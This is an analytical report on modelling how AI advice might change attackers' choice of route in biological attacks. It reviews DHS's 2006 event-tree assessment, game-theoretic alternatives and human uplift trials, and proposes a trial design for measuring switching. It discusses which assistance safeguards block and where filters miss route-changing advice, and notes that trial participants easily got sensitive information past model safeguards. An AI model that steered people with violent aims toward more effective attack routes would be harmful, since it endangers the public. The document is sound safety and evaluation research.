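DHS had used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later one, with a probability on every branch. The method came from studies of nuclear reactor safety, where the branches stand for things like equipment working or failing. DHS's tree had 17 stages. Some were outside the attacker's control, such as the authorities intercepting the plot, and others were the attacker's own decisions, including which of 28 biological agents to use. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the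 Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains that the tree handled both kinds in the same way, using probabilities estimated by experts. The tree therefore treated the choice of agent as an event node, where chance determines the outcome, rather than a decision node, where the attacker chooses.

The calculation had the same form as the route-share formula. For each agent in turn, DHS's analysts set the probability that the attacker would choose it to 1 and worked out the risk. They then combined the 28 results using the experts' probabilities for each choice. This improved on a fixed chain because the assessment covered many routes and gave each one a share. But the shares were inputs, so if a new defence had made one agent useless, that agent's share would have stayed the same until somebody asked the experts again.

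DHS also divided its results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. The committee was not told the constant, so it could not recover the absolute risks, and it thought this made the results useless for deciding how to manage those risks. The scaling would also hide much of the effect of AI advice. For example, the published figures would not change if advice doubled the expected deaths from every agent.

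The committee's main objection was that terrorists choose their means to achieve their aims, and change them in response to what defenders do. It wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrated the point with the attacks of September 2001. Experts using DHS's method would have given a small probability to the choice of target and another to the choice of aeroplanes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

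The example is more convincing as a criticism of the experts than of the arithmetic. Each path in a tree with many branches must have a small probability, but dividing the tree more finely does not reduce the total over all paths. The method misleads only if people judge each path on its own, or if the experts give too little weight to the path that attackers take. The committee's other complaint, that the shares stay fixed when circumstances change, is harder to answer.

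### Three ways to model the choice

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed decision trees, an optimisation model and game theory as replacements.

A decision tree keeps most of the event tree but represents each of the attacker's choices as a decision node. At an event node, the analyst averages the branches' expected damage, weighted by probability, while at a decision node the analyst takes the highest. Suppose route A succeeds with probability 0.005 and route B with probability 0.02, success on either route does the same harm, and experts expect 90% of attackers to take A. An event node gives an overall chance of success of 0.0065 (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02), while a decision node gives 0.02.

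The two trees also give different values for a defence. If a new measure cuts B's chance to 0.002, the figure at the event node falls 28% to 0.0047. At the decision node, the attacker moves to A and the figure falls 75% to 0.005. Modelling an attacker who adapts can therefore make a defence look more useful, as it does here because the decision tree had every attacker choosing B before the new measure.

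The optimisation model has three steps. The defender first chooses a set of investments within a budget, and they are large enough for the attacker to see. The attacker then picks the attack that will do the most damage, and the defender responds with whatever the earlier investments have paid for. The defender's problem is:

min over d, max over a, min over m of (damage_{d,a} − mitigation_{d,a,m})

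Here d is the set of investments, a is the attack, m is the response, damage is the expected damage before the response, and mitigation is the amount the response saves. In this invented example, the defender can protect only one of two routes, and the figures are the expected damage left after the response:

| Defender's choice | Attacker takes A | Attacker takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 1 | 6 |
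| Protect B | 4 | 2 |

If the defender protects A, the attacker sees this and takes B, causing damage of 6. If the defender protects B, the attacker takes A, causing damage of 4. The best visible defence is therefore to protect B.

In the simplest game-theory model, each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. The National Academies appendix relies on the minimax theorem. When one side's loss is the other's gain, there is always a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing alone. Sometimes each strategy is a single choice, and otherwise the players choose at random with particular odds. In the table, the defender protects A two times in seven and the attacker takes A four times in seven, which gives expected damage of about 3.1. The calculation therefore produces the route shares, 57% and 43%. Expected damage is lower than the 4 in the optimisation model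 because the attacker cannot see which route is protected.

The committee thought a single method might not be enough, and it also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. Red teaming doesn't help decision makers compare investments, but it is fairly cheap and can show them what they have overlooked. The players can think of a route that is not on the analyst's list, which none of the three mathematical methods can do.

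Some members of the committee took the argument further. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) models the defender's decisions before and after an attack and the attacker's decisions during it. The model includes uncertainty about whether the attack would work, whether anyone would detect it and how much harm it would do. The paper uses invented data, so it demonstrates how to run such a model but does not test whether it predicts attackers' choices. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Brown and Cox (2011) similarly warned against treating terrorists' actions much like random failures in nature or in engineered systems.

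### The Department's reply

DHS (2008) reviewed a draft of the committee's report and rejected its conclusion that nobody should base decisions on the 2006 assessment. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, so DHS argued that their figures already reflected an intelligent adversary. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had made the same point at a meeting in 2007.

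DHS also asked Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell to poll specialists and review the literature. Based on their findings, it described estimating the probabilities of terrorist decisions as reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. The exercise was informal and DHS commissioned it in its own defence, but it suggests that the field was divided. DHS added that a simpler comparison of the agents on several criteria had confirmed 75 to 80% of the rankings. That is evidence that the rankings did not depend entirely on one method, but it can't show that either method would predict what attackers choose.

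The decision tree and the optimisation model assume that the attacker can tell which choices will do the most damage. DHS's strongest argument was that the US government could not always predict this, even after years of work, and that terrorists were unlikely to have such sophisticated models. An accurate model would have to use the consequences that the attacker expects, and DHS said that nobody had that information.

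Ezell and his co-authors also defended event trees in 2010, and Ezell and Collins (2010) replied to Parnell, Smith and Moxley. The case for event trees is that a probability always depends on what people know when they estimate it, so analysts can revise it when they learn more. A model in which attackers respond to defences also has to assume that attackers can observe those defences, and nobody knows how much they see.

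The committee partly answered the point about knowledge by calling the optimisation model very conservative, because the defender has to prepare for the worst attack. If terrorists want something other than maximum deaths, or misjudge their options, a defender who is trying to minimise deaths will do better than the model predicts. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* describes the model's aim as prescriptive, meaning that it recommends investments, while DHS's model was descriptive.

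This is a good defence of the model as a planning tool. If a vaccine stockpile has to last ten years, it makes sense to assume that attackers will learn the best route in that time. But estimating how much an AI system adds to the danger requires predicting what attackers would do with and without it, and an assumption that was safe for planning can make that prediction badly wrong.

### Why a perfect planner gains nothing from advice

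Suppose an attacker already knows every route and judges each one correctly. With or without AI, this attacker picks a route that succeeds with probability 0.02 over one that succeeds with probability 0.005. The chance of success is 0.02 in both cases, so the uplift is 1.0, meaning no gain. In the earlier two-route example, where everyone started on the worse route and half of them moved, attacks became 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

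The decision tree still captures other kinds of help. If AI raised the chance of success on B from 0.02 to 0.03, the result would rise by half. If it raised A's chance to 0.04, the attacker would move to A. The model leaves out only the gain from learning about a route or correcting a mistake, which is most of what advice provides at the planning stage.

An event tree has the opposite weakness, because it can start with most attackers on a poor route but keeps them there until experts supply new shares for each route. DHS is right that analysts can reassess, but that depends on someone realising that the shares have changed. Two years between assessments is also a long time when AI companies release several generations of models in that period.

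A model of AI advice therefore has to let the attacker's knowledge vary. The simplest version keeps the perfect planner but limits the known-route set. Suppose everyone knows route A, a fraction k also knows route B, and each person takes the best route they know. The chance of success is then:

P = (1 − k) × 0.005 + k × 0.02

If advice tells everyone about B, the chance becomes 0.02 whatever k was, so the uplift depends entirely on how many people already knew.

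| Share who already know B | Chance without AI | Chance if everyone learns of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.0065 | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.0185 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The bottom row of the table is the perfect planner. Attackers in the top row are more likely to be underestimated, because they look harmless before they get advice. DHS thought it unrealistic to expect terrorists to know which early choices would lead to the most harm. If that was right in 2008, attackers were closer to the top row than the bottom, and an adviser who could tell them which choices those were would have made a large difference. DHS's argument made the risk look smaller at the time, but it also suggests that AI advice could have a larger effect.

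### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios and Rios Insua take a middle position between the committee and DHS. Their approach, adversarial risk analysis, keeps the choice model's maximising attacker but makes the defender uncertain about him. Standard game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both agree on how likely the possibilities are. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide their aims and beliefs.

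The defender begins by writing down the decision as the attacker would see it, with his options, their chances of success and their value to him. For each number she doesn't know, she gives a range and says how likely the values in it are. A computer draws one value from every range, finds the option that looks best to that imagined attacker, and records it. After thousands of draws, the fraction in which a route came out best is its estimated share:

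π_r = probability that Q̂_r × B_r − C_r is higher than for any other route

The capital letters show that the defender is uncertain about the attacker's estimate of success, the value he puts on the effect and the cost he perceives. She then treats his choice as a chance event with these probabilities and looks for her own best defence. The result is an event node of the kind DHS wanted, but its probabilities come from a model of the attacker's decision, as the committee wanted.

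In one of the paper's examples, a defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the threat comes from one class of attacker and a 20% chance that it comes from another, and gives each class its own ranges. Since the attackers cannot see her decision, she must also estimate what they expect her to do. That depends on what they think she believes about them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add. She then uses a distribution that expresses ignorance and checks how much the answer depends on it.

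The analyst represents advice by changing the ranges for the attacker's beliefs. Suppose again that A succeeds with probability 0.005 and B with probability 0.02, that attackers judge A correctly, and that they care only about success. Without AI, their estimates of B's chance are spread evenly between 0 and 0.006, so only one in six thinks B is better, and the overall chance of success is 0.0075. With AI, the estimates are spread evenly between 0.002 and 0.014. Three quarters now prefer B, and the overall chance rises to about 0.016, an uplift of 2.2. All the attackers are still maximisers and still underrate B, but more of them now rate it above A.

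In the basic version, the list of options is the same at every level of the analysis, so an attacker can misjudge a route but can't be unaware of it. An analyst could fix this by also drawing at random which routes each imagined attacker knows. The method also needs a lot of computing because, according to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025), the analyst has to alternate between simulating the attacker's decision and optimising the defender's. More seriously, somebody has to supply the ranges, and DHS's complaint that no data exist on what attackers expect applies here too. The analyst can at least use the method to see how much the answer depends on the missing data.

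### Where route shares could come from

Analysts can ask experts, study past attackers or run experiments in which people choose between routes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these three kinds of evidence for risk models in general, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists.

Experts can give an estimate for any route, including ones that nobody has tried. To assess the effect of AI advice, they could divide 100 imagined actors among the routes and the option of giving up, once without AI and once with it. But Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both the subject and the AI systems, and that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to start from. Using language models in place of experts would be cheaper, but the workshop paper warns that this is circular, because the systems providing the estimates are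 of the same kind as the ones being assessed. This is a particular problem for route shares, since the analyst would be asking a model how persuasive its own advice is.

Past cases show what real attackers did, and the evidence that attackers switched routes after governments tightened security suggests that the share taking each route does change. But there are very few cases. If 3 of 20 comparable attackers took route B, the best estimate of its share would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. With the success rates above, the overall chance of success could be from 0.0055 to 0.0107. Jackson and colleagues add that incident reports often omit the tools attackers used, and that attacks in which AI played no part will become harder to find as people use it for more of their work.

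A record of past choices can also fit two explanations with opposite implications. If 10% of attackers took route B, perhaps only 10% had heard of it and all of them preferred it. Or perhaps everyone had heard of it and 90% wanted something only route A could give them. Telling everyone about B would raise its share to 100% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second.

Experiments can separate these explanations, because researchers can ask participants which routes they know and what they think of them before giving advice to half of the group. Participants would be volunteers working on harmless substitutes, so the share choosing each route would not carry over to attackers, but the change that advice causes might carry over better. Case records could supply rough starting shares, experiments could estimate how far advice moves them, and experts could adjust the result for people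 with violent aims. Jackson and colleagues think combining the three kinds of evidence is desirable, but say that nobody has settled on a principled way to do it.

### What the workshop left open

The dispute about event trees is also unsettled for AI. Jackson and colleagues list several possible structures for risk models, including event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) and influence diagrams, which can include decisions. They found no agreement on which structure suits which risk. They also say that most current models describe one likely attack at a single point in time, against a defender who does not respond, and they doubt that one representative attack is enough to describe a whole year.

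An analyst could add defender responses, changes over time, or a simulation of many individual attackers, but each addition needs more numbers. Adding routes also adds possible correlations. Two three-stage routes have six success rates and 15 pairs that might be correlated, while five such routes have 15 rates and 105 pairs. Most models assume no correlations. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified for AI, because a system that helps with one step will often help with others. Some participants doubted that the available data could support more complicated models.

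The modelled scenarios may also be a small part of all the possible ones, and there is no objective test for when a set is large enough. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest treating many estimates as lower bounds. Lower bounds can help in comparing safeguards, but are less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which needs an upper bound or a worst case. When attackers can change routes, the estimate for one scenario may not even be a lower bound, because it can be too high if AI draws some of that scenario's attackers to another.

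Participants largely agreed that the field should use several models with different assumptions rather than look for one best model. When the models agree, decision makers can be more confident, and when they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter. This only works if the models differ in the relevant assumptions. If they all keep attackers on one route, for example, they could agree closely and all be wrong about the effect of AI advice.

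A fixed chain and a perfect planner would make a more informative pair. In the two-route example, the chance of success with AI is 0.006 under the fixed chain and 0.02 under the perfect planner. If a company's limit were 0.03, both figures would be below it, and the company would not need to know what share of attackers takes each route. If the limit were 0.01, it would be exceeded only if more than 29% of attackers moved to B.

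### Safeguards and thresholds written around one scenario

AI companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities often refer to "meaningful uplift" for someone making a particular kind of weapon. Jackson and colleagues think such phrases identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. A numerical threshold would not be enough if it still applied to only one route. California's SB-53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a contribution to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This kind of definition can cover every route, but a developer who tests only one route will have evidence only about that route.

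An uplift threshold also has to specify what people knew beforehand. The same advice gives a ratio of 4.0 for people who have never heard of the better route and 1.0 for people who all know it. A developer could therefore find little uplift by testing well-informed participants, or by giving every participant the same route to work on. An absolute limit on the chance of success avoids the baseline problem, though it is harder to estimate. Using both would be safer, because a ratio can show that an AI system has made a difference and an absolute figure can show whether the result is dangerous.

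The main implication for safeguards is that blocking technical help may leave most of the danger in place. In the two-route example, half the attackers move to B and the overall chance of success with AI is 0.013. Suppose the developer blocks all help with planning on A but lets the system compare the routes. The chance of success on A returns to 0.005, but the overall chance falls only 4%, to 0.0125. If the developer instead blocks the comparison and leaves the help with A in place, everyone stays on A and the overall chance falls 54%, to 0.006. These percentages come from the example's invented numbers, and blocking comparisons would achieve much less if most attackers could find B on the web.

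Blocking comparisons would also affect a larger number of legitimate users. Historians, students, journalists and emergency planners have reasons to ask in general terms why some kinds of attack fail more often than others, and the answers may be in any library. Advice that fits a method to a particular person's skills and means is a better target for safeguards, especially if that person has said they want to hurt people. A filter that looks only for technical detail would miss this advice, because a recommendation can change someone's route without including technical detail.

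Jackson and colleagues report a proposal to list the assumptions and evidence behind each number in a risk model, so that analysts can see which assumptions new information has undermined. Route shares belong on that list even when the model doesn't mention them, since a fixed chain assumes that its route has a share of 100%. Workshop participants thought that the release of a much more capable AI system, or a new kind of attack, should prompt a review. Records of how people use AI systems could also help analysts detect changes in route shares. If more people who express violent aims ask which method to choose, and fewer ask for help with a method they have already chosen, the shares are probably changing.

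Publishing the results would be risky, because a table comparing real routes by their chances of success would give attackers the same advice the model was meant to study. Workshop participants suggested sharing a model's structure more widely than its numbers, and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies. Developers could then say publicly whether they had accounted for changes of route, and let outside reviewers check the estimates in private.

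## What human studies of AI help have measured about route choice

Experiments are the most direct way to measure how much AI advice changes people's choice of route. Since 2023, researchers have run several that compare people working on an attack plan or a related task with AI to people working without it. How much we can learn about route choice from these experiments depends on whether participants could choose their route, what the researchers measured, and whether they compared the routes people chose.

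### Early studies of written plans

Participants in the RAND trial had the most freedom. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams of three researchers played malicious groups. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. Four fictional scenarios set the group's aims, location, target population and resources, but apparently let the team choose the agent and method. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had both the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Three more teams, all with AI, had different backgrounds from the rest.

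Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). The researchers combined the two scores into a viability score using the geometric mean:

Viability = √(B × O)

A plan with one weak half gets a low viability score. Scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, while their ordinary average would be 5. Among the 12 main teams, those with AI averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

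Mouton and colleagues compared the teams by score, not by the agent or method they chose, so the results may have hidden changes of route. One team with AI avoided some of the harder biological problems instead of solving them, and put its effort into other parts of the plan. It scored 5.11, while the internet-only team in the same scenario scored 4.32. This looks like switching, but the scores don't show whether the AI or a team member had the idea. The gap is also small compared with the differences between teams with similar access. The three extra teams all had AI and scored 1.25, 2.12 and 5.24.

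OpenAI's 2024 study set the agent and process for each task, so participants could not choose their own. Accuracy gains with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and were not statistically significant. Graders also scored innovation, meaning approaches that the marking scheme had not anticipated. Innovation scores were low with or without GPT-4, and OpenAI suggested that participants had no need for new techniques when well-known ones were enough. These scores would miss most switching, because a participant who moved to a well-known method that was new to them would not be scored as innovative.

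In the same year, Meta tested its Llama 3 model by having two-person teams write attack plans, and also reported no significant uplift. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating early results like these as conclusive, because a study's design affects its results. This is particularly true of route choice, since the wording of the task can rule out switching.

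### Newer trials

Gupta and colleagues' trial is much larger, with 527 participants. The researchers fixed the budget as well as the domain, agent and target. Participants could still choose how to obtain what the plan required, but the published scores don't show whether people with AI chose differently from people without it.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring range. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise a plan they had written without it. A pre-release model met this test in one of the four domains. It no longer did after its developers changed its training and content filters.

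Uneven results like these make route choice more important. If AI helps more in one domain than in others, people who can choose may move to that domain, which could make the overall uplift larger than the average of the four separate results. Participants in this trial could not move because the researchers had assigned them to domains based on what they had studied.

The revision part of the trial could still provide evidence about switching. Nearly 180 people wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Independent coders could compare the two versions and count how many people changed how they planned to obtain materials. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so the count would include changes that people would have made anyway with another four hours to think.

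The AI company Reflection ran a far smaller trial that left participants even less choice of route (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for one pathogen chosen by the researchers. Ten used Beam, the company's first openly available model, and ten used another open model, Kimi K3. There was no comparison group without AI. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group had a higher average (6.6 against 0.4), but one person earned about 85% of its points.

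Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. For Beam, this is reasonable on that task even without a no-AI group, because scores can't be negative, so a group averaging 0.4 can't have gained much. But people who fail at an assigned task might choose a different one if they could, and the trial couldn't test this.

A marking scheme can also work against alternatives. In one of Reflection's automated biology tests, which didn't involve human participants, Beam often proposed approaches that the scheme didn't recognise, and got little or no credit for them. The approaches may have been poor, but judges who follow a scheme built around known methods may also mark down a good alternative that nobody anticipated.

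Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work instead of written plans. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did tend to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

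The researchers set the goals, so participants could not switch to different ones, but they had to work out their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. In one task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without AI. Of all these trials, this task comes closest to measuring how AI affects a choice. The models often recommended the wrong materials in it, so a more capable model might have a different effect.

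People with AI were also more likely to start the tasks. The route-share formula includes making no attempt as an option, so if the same thing happened among attackers, AI would raise the share who try a route even if their chance of finishing stayed the same.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger gain on computer-based biology problems, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers set the problems, so participants had no route to choose. In one of the longer tasks, the researchers also gave participants the published paper that described the method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because participants did not have to find the paper themselves.

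Anthropic's trials tested how well people could plan to acquire biological weapons, a stage where a change of route could matter a great deal. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Gupta and colleagues list the gains as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each group. These ratios can't be used to determine whether AI improved the approach a person would have taken anyway or showed them a different one.

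The smallest trial in the table is the Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten people tried the same harmless task with materials the researchers supplied. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished.

| Study | Participants | Who chose the route | What researchers measured | Did they compare routes? |
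|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Mostly the teams | Feasibility of plans | No |
| OpenAI | 100 people | Researchers | Quality of five written answers | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people | Researchers, except how to obtain materials | Quality and likely success of plans | No |
| Reflection | 20 people | Researchers | Quality of plans | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Researchers | Accuracy of answers | No |
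| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Researchers, except methods and materials | Completed laboratory tasks | Only whether requests for materials were correct |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 people | Researchers | Completed laboratory stages | No |

None of these studies reports that AI changed the route people chose. This is not evidence against such an effect, because most participants had no route to choose and the researchers were asking other questions.

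### What each kind of trial can miss

When researchers assign the route, any uplift they find is easing, because participants can't switch routes. OpenAI assigned tasks because it wanted to see which stages AI helped with and to use objective marking schemes with correct answers, which are hard to write for an open-ended exercise. Fixed tasks also remove a source of variation between participants.

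When participants can choose a route, their scores may include the effect of switching without showing it. Suppose participants can take either of two invented routes, A or B, and graders mark their plans out of 10 for accuracy and completeness. Plans for B get lower marks because people have written less about that route. AI raises the average mark on each route by half a point and also moves many people to B.

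| Group | Share choosing B | Average mark on A | Average mark on B | Average mark overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| With AI | 60% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Suppose an attempt on A succeeds with probability 0.005 and an attempt on B with probability 0.02, and AI changes neither figure. The overall chance of success would still rise from 0.008 to 0.014, an increase of 75%, because a larger share of attempts would be on B. The researchers would report a gain of 0.1 and probably conclude that AI made almost no difference.

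Graders could avoid this problem by estimating how likely each plan is to work, as Gupta and colleagues' experts did. The average would then include the benefit of a better choice, if the graders judged both routes correctly. But a developer still couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the choice, and so wouldn't know whether to restrict technical help or comparisons between routes.

### A trial that would measure switching

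Researchers could separate the two effects by varying both whether people have AI and whether they can change route. Everyone would start with the same goal and internet access, list the routes they could think of, pick one, and estimate how likely each was to work. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups, two with AI and two without. In each pair, one group would have to keep its first choice and the other could change it.

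Suppose 80% of people first choose route A and 20% choose B. On A, 20% of people succeed without AI and 25% succeed with it. On B, 50% succeed either way. Without AI nobody changes route, but with AI a quarter of those who chose A and are free to change move to B. The success rates would be:

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must keep first choice | 26% | 30% | 4 points |
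| Can change route | 26% | 35% | 9 points |

The four-point gain among people who kept their route comes from easing. The extra five points among people who could change routes come from switching, and the route-share formula gives the same split. In a real trial, some people would also change routes without AI, so the comparison needs a group that is free to change but has no AI.

People who are asked to choose a route first may be reluctant to abandon it, which would make the trial understate switching. Researchers could instead assign routes at random, in the proportions that unaided people choose. But many participants would then be working on a route that didn't suit them, and the effect of AI advice would be mixed up with the effect of losing their own choice. Asking first is better for separating easing from switching, and a small extra group that is never asked could show how much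 the question affects people.

Participants should record their choice again before each later stage. If researchers see only the finished plan, they can't tell whether someone considered another route and dropped it, or changed route because a later stage went badly. Repeated records are practical, since Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best answer so far, and their confidence in it, at regular intervals.

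Researchers shouldn't show participants a list of routes, because the list would tell the group without AI about options that only AI might have suggested. Coders could sort the answers into categories afterwards, using definitions fixed in advance and without knowing who had access to AI. Each category should be broad enough to contain a reasonable number of people, because if every small difference counts as a new route, almost everyone will appear to have switched.

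Changing routes does not always improve a person's chance of success. Before anyone chooses, independent judges could therefore estimate each participant's chance on each main route, based on tests of skill and the money and time available. Moving from A to B raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points for a novice with a 10% chance on A and a 40% chance on B, but lowers it by 20 points for a skilled person with a 60% chance on A and a 40% chance on B. Both moves count equally in the route shares, so researchers would need the judges' estimates to tell them apart. They could check those estimates against the actual results of the people who had to keep their first choice.

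### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the shift. If a share p₁ of people without AI choose route B, and a share p₂ of people with AI do, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. For a shift from 20% to 40%:

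n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 78

A more exact version of the formula gives 82, so about 80 people per group is enough. That means 160 people for the two free groups, or 320 for all four groups. Detecting smaller shifts would take far more people.

| Share choosing B without AI | Share choosing B with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
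| 5% | 10% | 430 |

Hong and colleagues' trial had 76 and 77 people in its two groups, which would have been almost enough to detect the largest of these shifts if participants had been free to choose a route. OpenAI's study had 50 people with GPT-4 and 50 without, which would have been enough only to detect a shift from 20% to about 45% or higher. In the RAND trial, each team made one plan, so its 45 participants would have provided only 15 choices.

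Switching would be much harder to detect from success rates alone. In the four-group example, the switching effect was five percentage points. Detecting it with the same power would take about 2,600 people per group, or more than 10,000 in total, because researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. Recording choices is therefore the practical way to detect switching, and researchers can then use the judges' estimates to gauge roughly how much it matters.

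The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift trials should rely on statistical tests. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and that outcomes are too hard to measure, so researchers should record in detail what happens at each point. The argument is strong for laboratory skill, where a trial of ten people can take months to plan and run, but weaker for route choice, which researchers can record in a few minutes and code as a simple category. Detailed records would still be useful for studying route choice, because chat logs can show whether the AI suggested the new route or the person asked about it first.

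The real shift in route choice might also be small. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best help available. If people ignore good route suggestions in the same way, researchers may need hundreds of participants per group to detect the shift, though it would be reassuring to learn that advice changes people's choices so little.

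### Harmless stand-in tasks

Researchers can't ask hundreds of volunteers to look for the best way to carry out an attack, so most of this work would have to use a harmless task. The Los Alamos researchers list five qualities of a good laboratory task, in order of importance. It should be safe even when people make mistakes, hard enough that few people succeed without AI, and similar to what an attacker in the chosen threat model would have to do. It should also come in segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and success should not depend on an observer's opinion.

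The pilot task was too easy, since most participants without AI finished it. The researchers suspect that finding a task that is both hard and realistic would take an immense amount of testing. They recommend using a task that fits the threat model and making it harder with constraints such as a time limit.

A study of route choice also needs a task with at least two workable routes that have different bottlenecks, and novices should not already know the routes equally well. For example, participants could be asked to record a room's temperature for a week. They might program a bare circuit board, where writing the code is the bottleneck, or adapt a ready-made device, where the bottleneck might be finding one that fits the budget. The record is either complete or not, so graders should rarely disagree. A pilot test could establish how often novices succeed on each route.

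If a study allowed several routes, researchers would also have to divide each one into stages to see whether AI helped someone through a difficult stage or led them to a route that avoids that stage.

Such a trial could show whether people take up a suggestion to change route, whether novices do so more than experts, and whether the advice suits the person. The shares of volunteers choosing each route would not carry over to attackers, and advice could have a larger or smaller effect on attackers than on volunteers. An attacker might stick to a symbolic method whatever the advice, or might search much harder for alternatives than a volunteer does.

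In a harmless trial, the assistant would also have no reason to refuse questions about thermometers, while one of the two models in the RAND trial refused many detailed questions and sent people back to the internet. A harmless trial therefore measures the influence of advice when safeguards play no part. This is still relevant because almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

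Researchers could test how well the results carry over by using several stand-in tasks that differ in cost, duration and familiarity. If AI advice led roughly the same share of people to change routes on every task, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar shift elsewhere. If the shift was large on one task and absent on another, a single trial would not reliably predict results on other tasks. Paying people for success and making them spend a limited budget on their chosen route would also lead them to take the choice more seriously than if they only gave an opinion on a form.

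### Why results by route should not be public

Publishing a comparison of real routes is risky even when the figures come from a model. A table of trial results would help an attacker more, because it would show which routes suited people with different skills, and readers would have good reason to trust figures checked by independent experts.

Researchers already withhold details that could help an attacker. OpenAI did not publish its full tasks or marking schemes. Reflection's advisers left several important items out of their marking scheme so that it would not be dangerous if someone obtained it. A study of route choice would need stricter limits, because even a list of options without technical detail could show someone what to look into.

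Researchers could instead publish a single number for how far the choices moved:

D = ½ × Σ |π_r(with AI) − π_r(without AI)|

D is the smallest share of people who would have to change route to turn one set of choices into the other. If two routes have shares of 80% and 20% without AI and 60% and 40% with it, D is 0.2. D doesn't identify the routes or indicate which worked better. It has to be compared with the value expected by chance, because two groups rarely divide in exactly the same way even when AI has no effect. With two groups of 80 people, each person equally likely to choose any of five routes, D averages about 0.13.

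Even a summary can be risky, because announcing that people who consulted a particular model moved to better routes tells attackers which model to consult. The developer should therefore see the result first and have time to change the model. Gupta and colleagues' trial followed this order, with mitigation and retesting before wider release. Researchers who use harmless tasks can publish everything, including the results for each route, so others can repeat the work.
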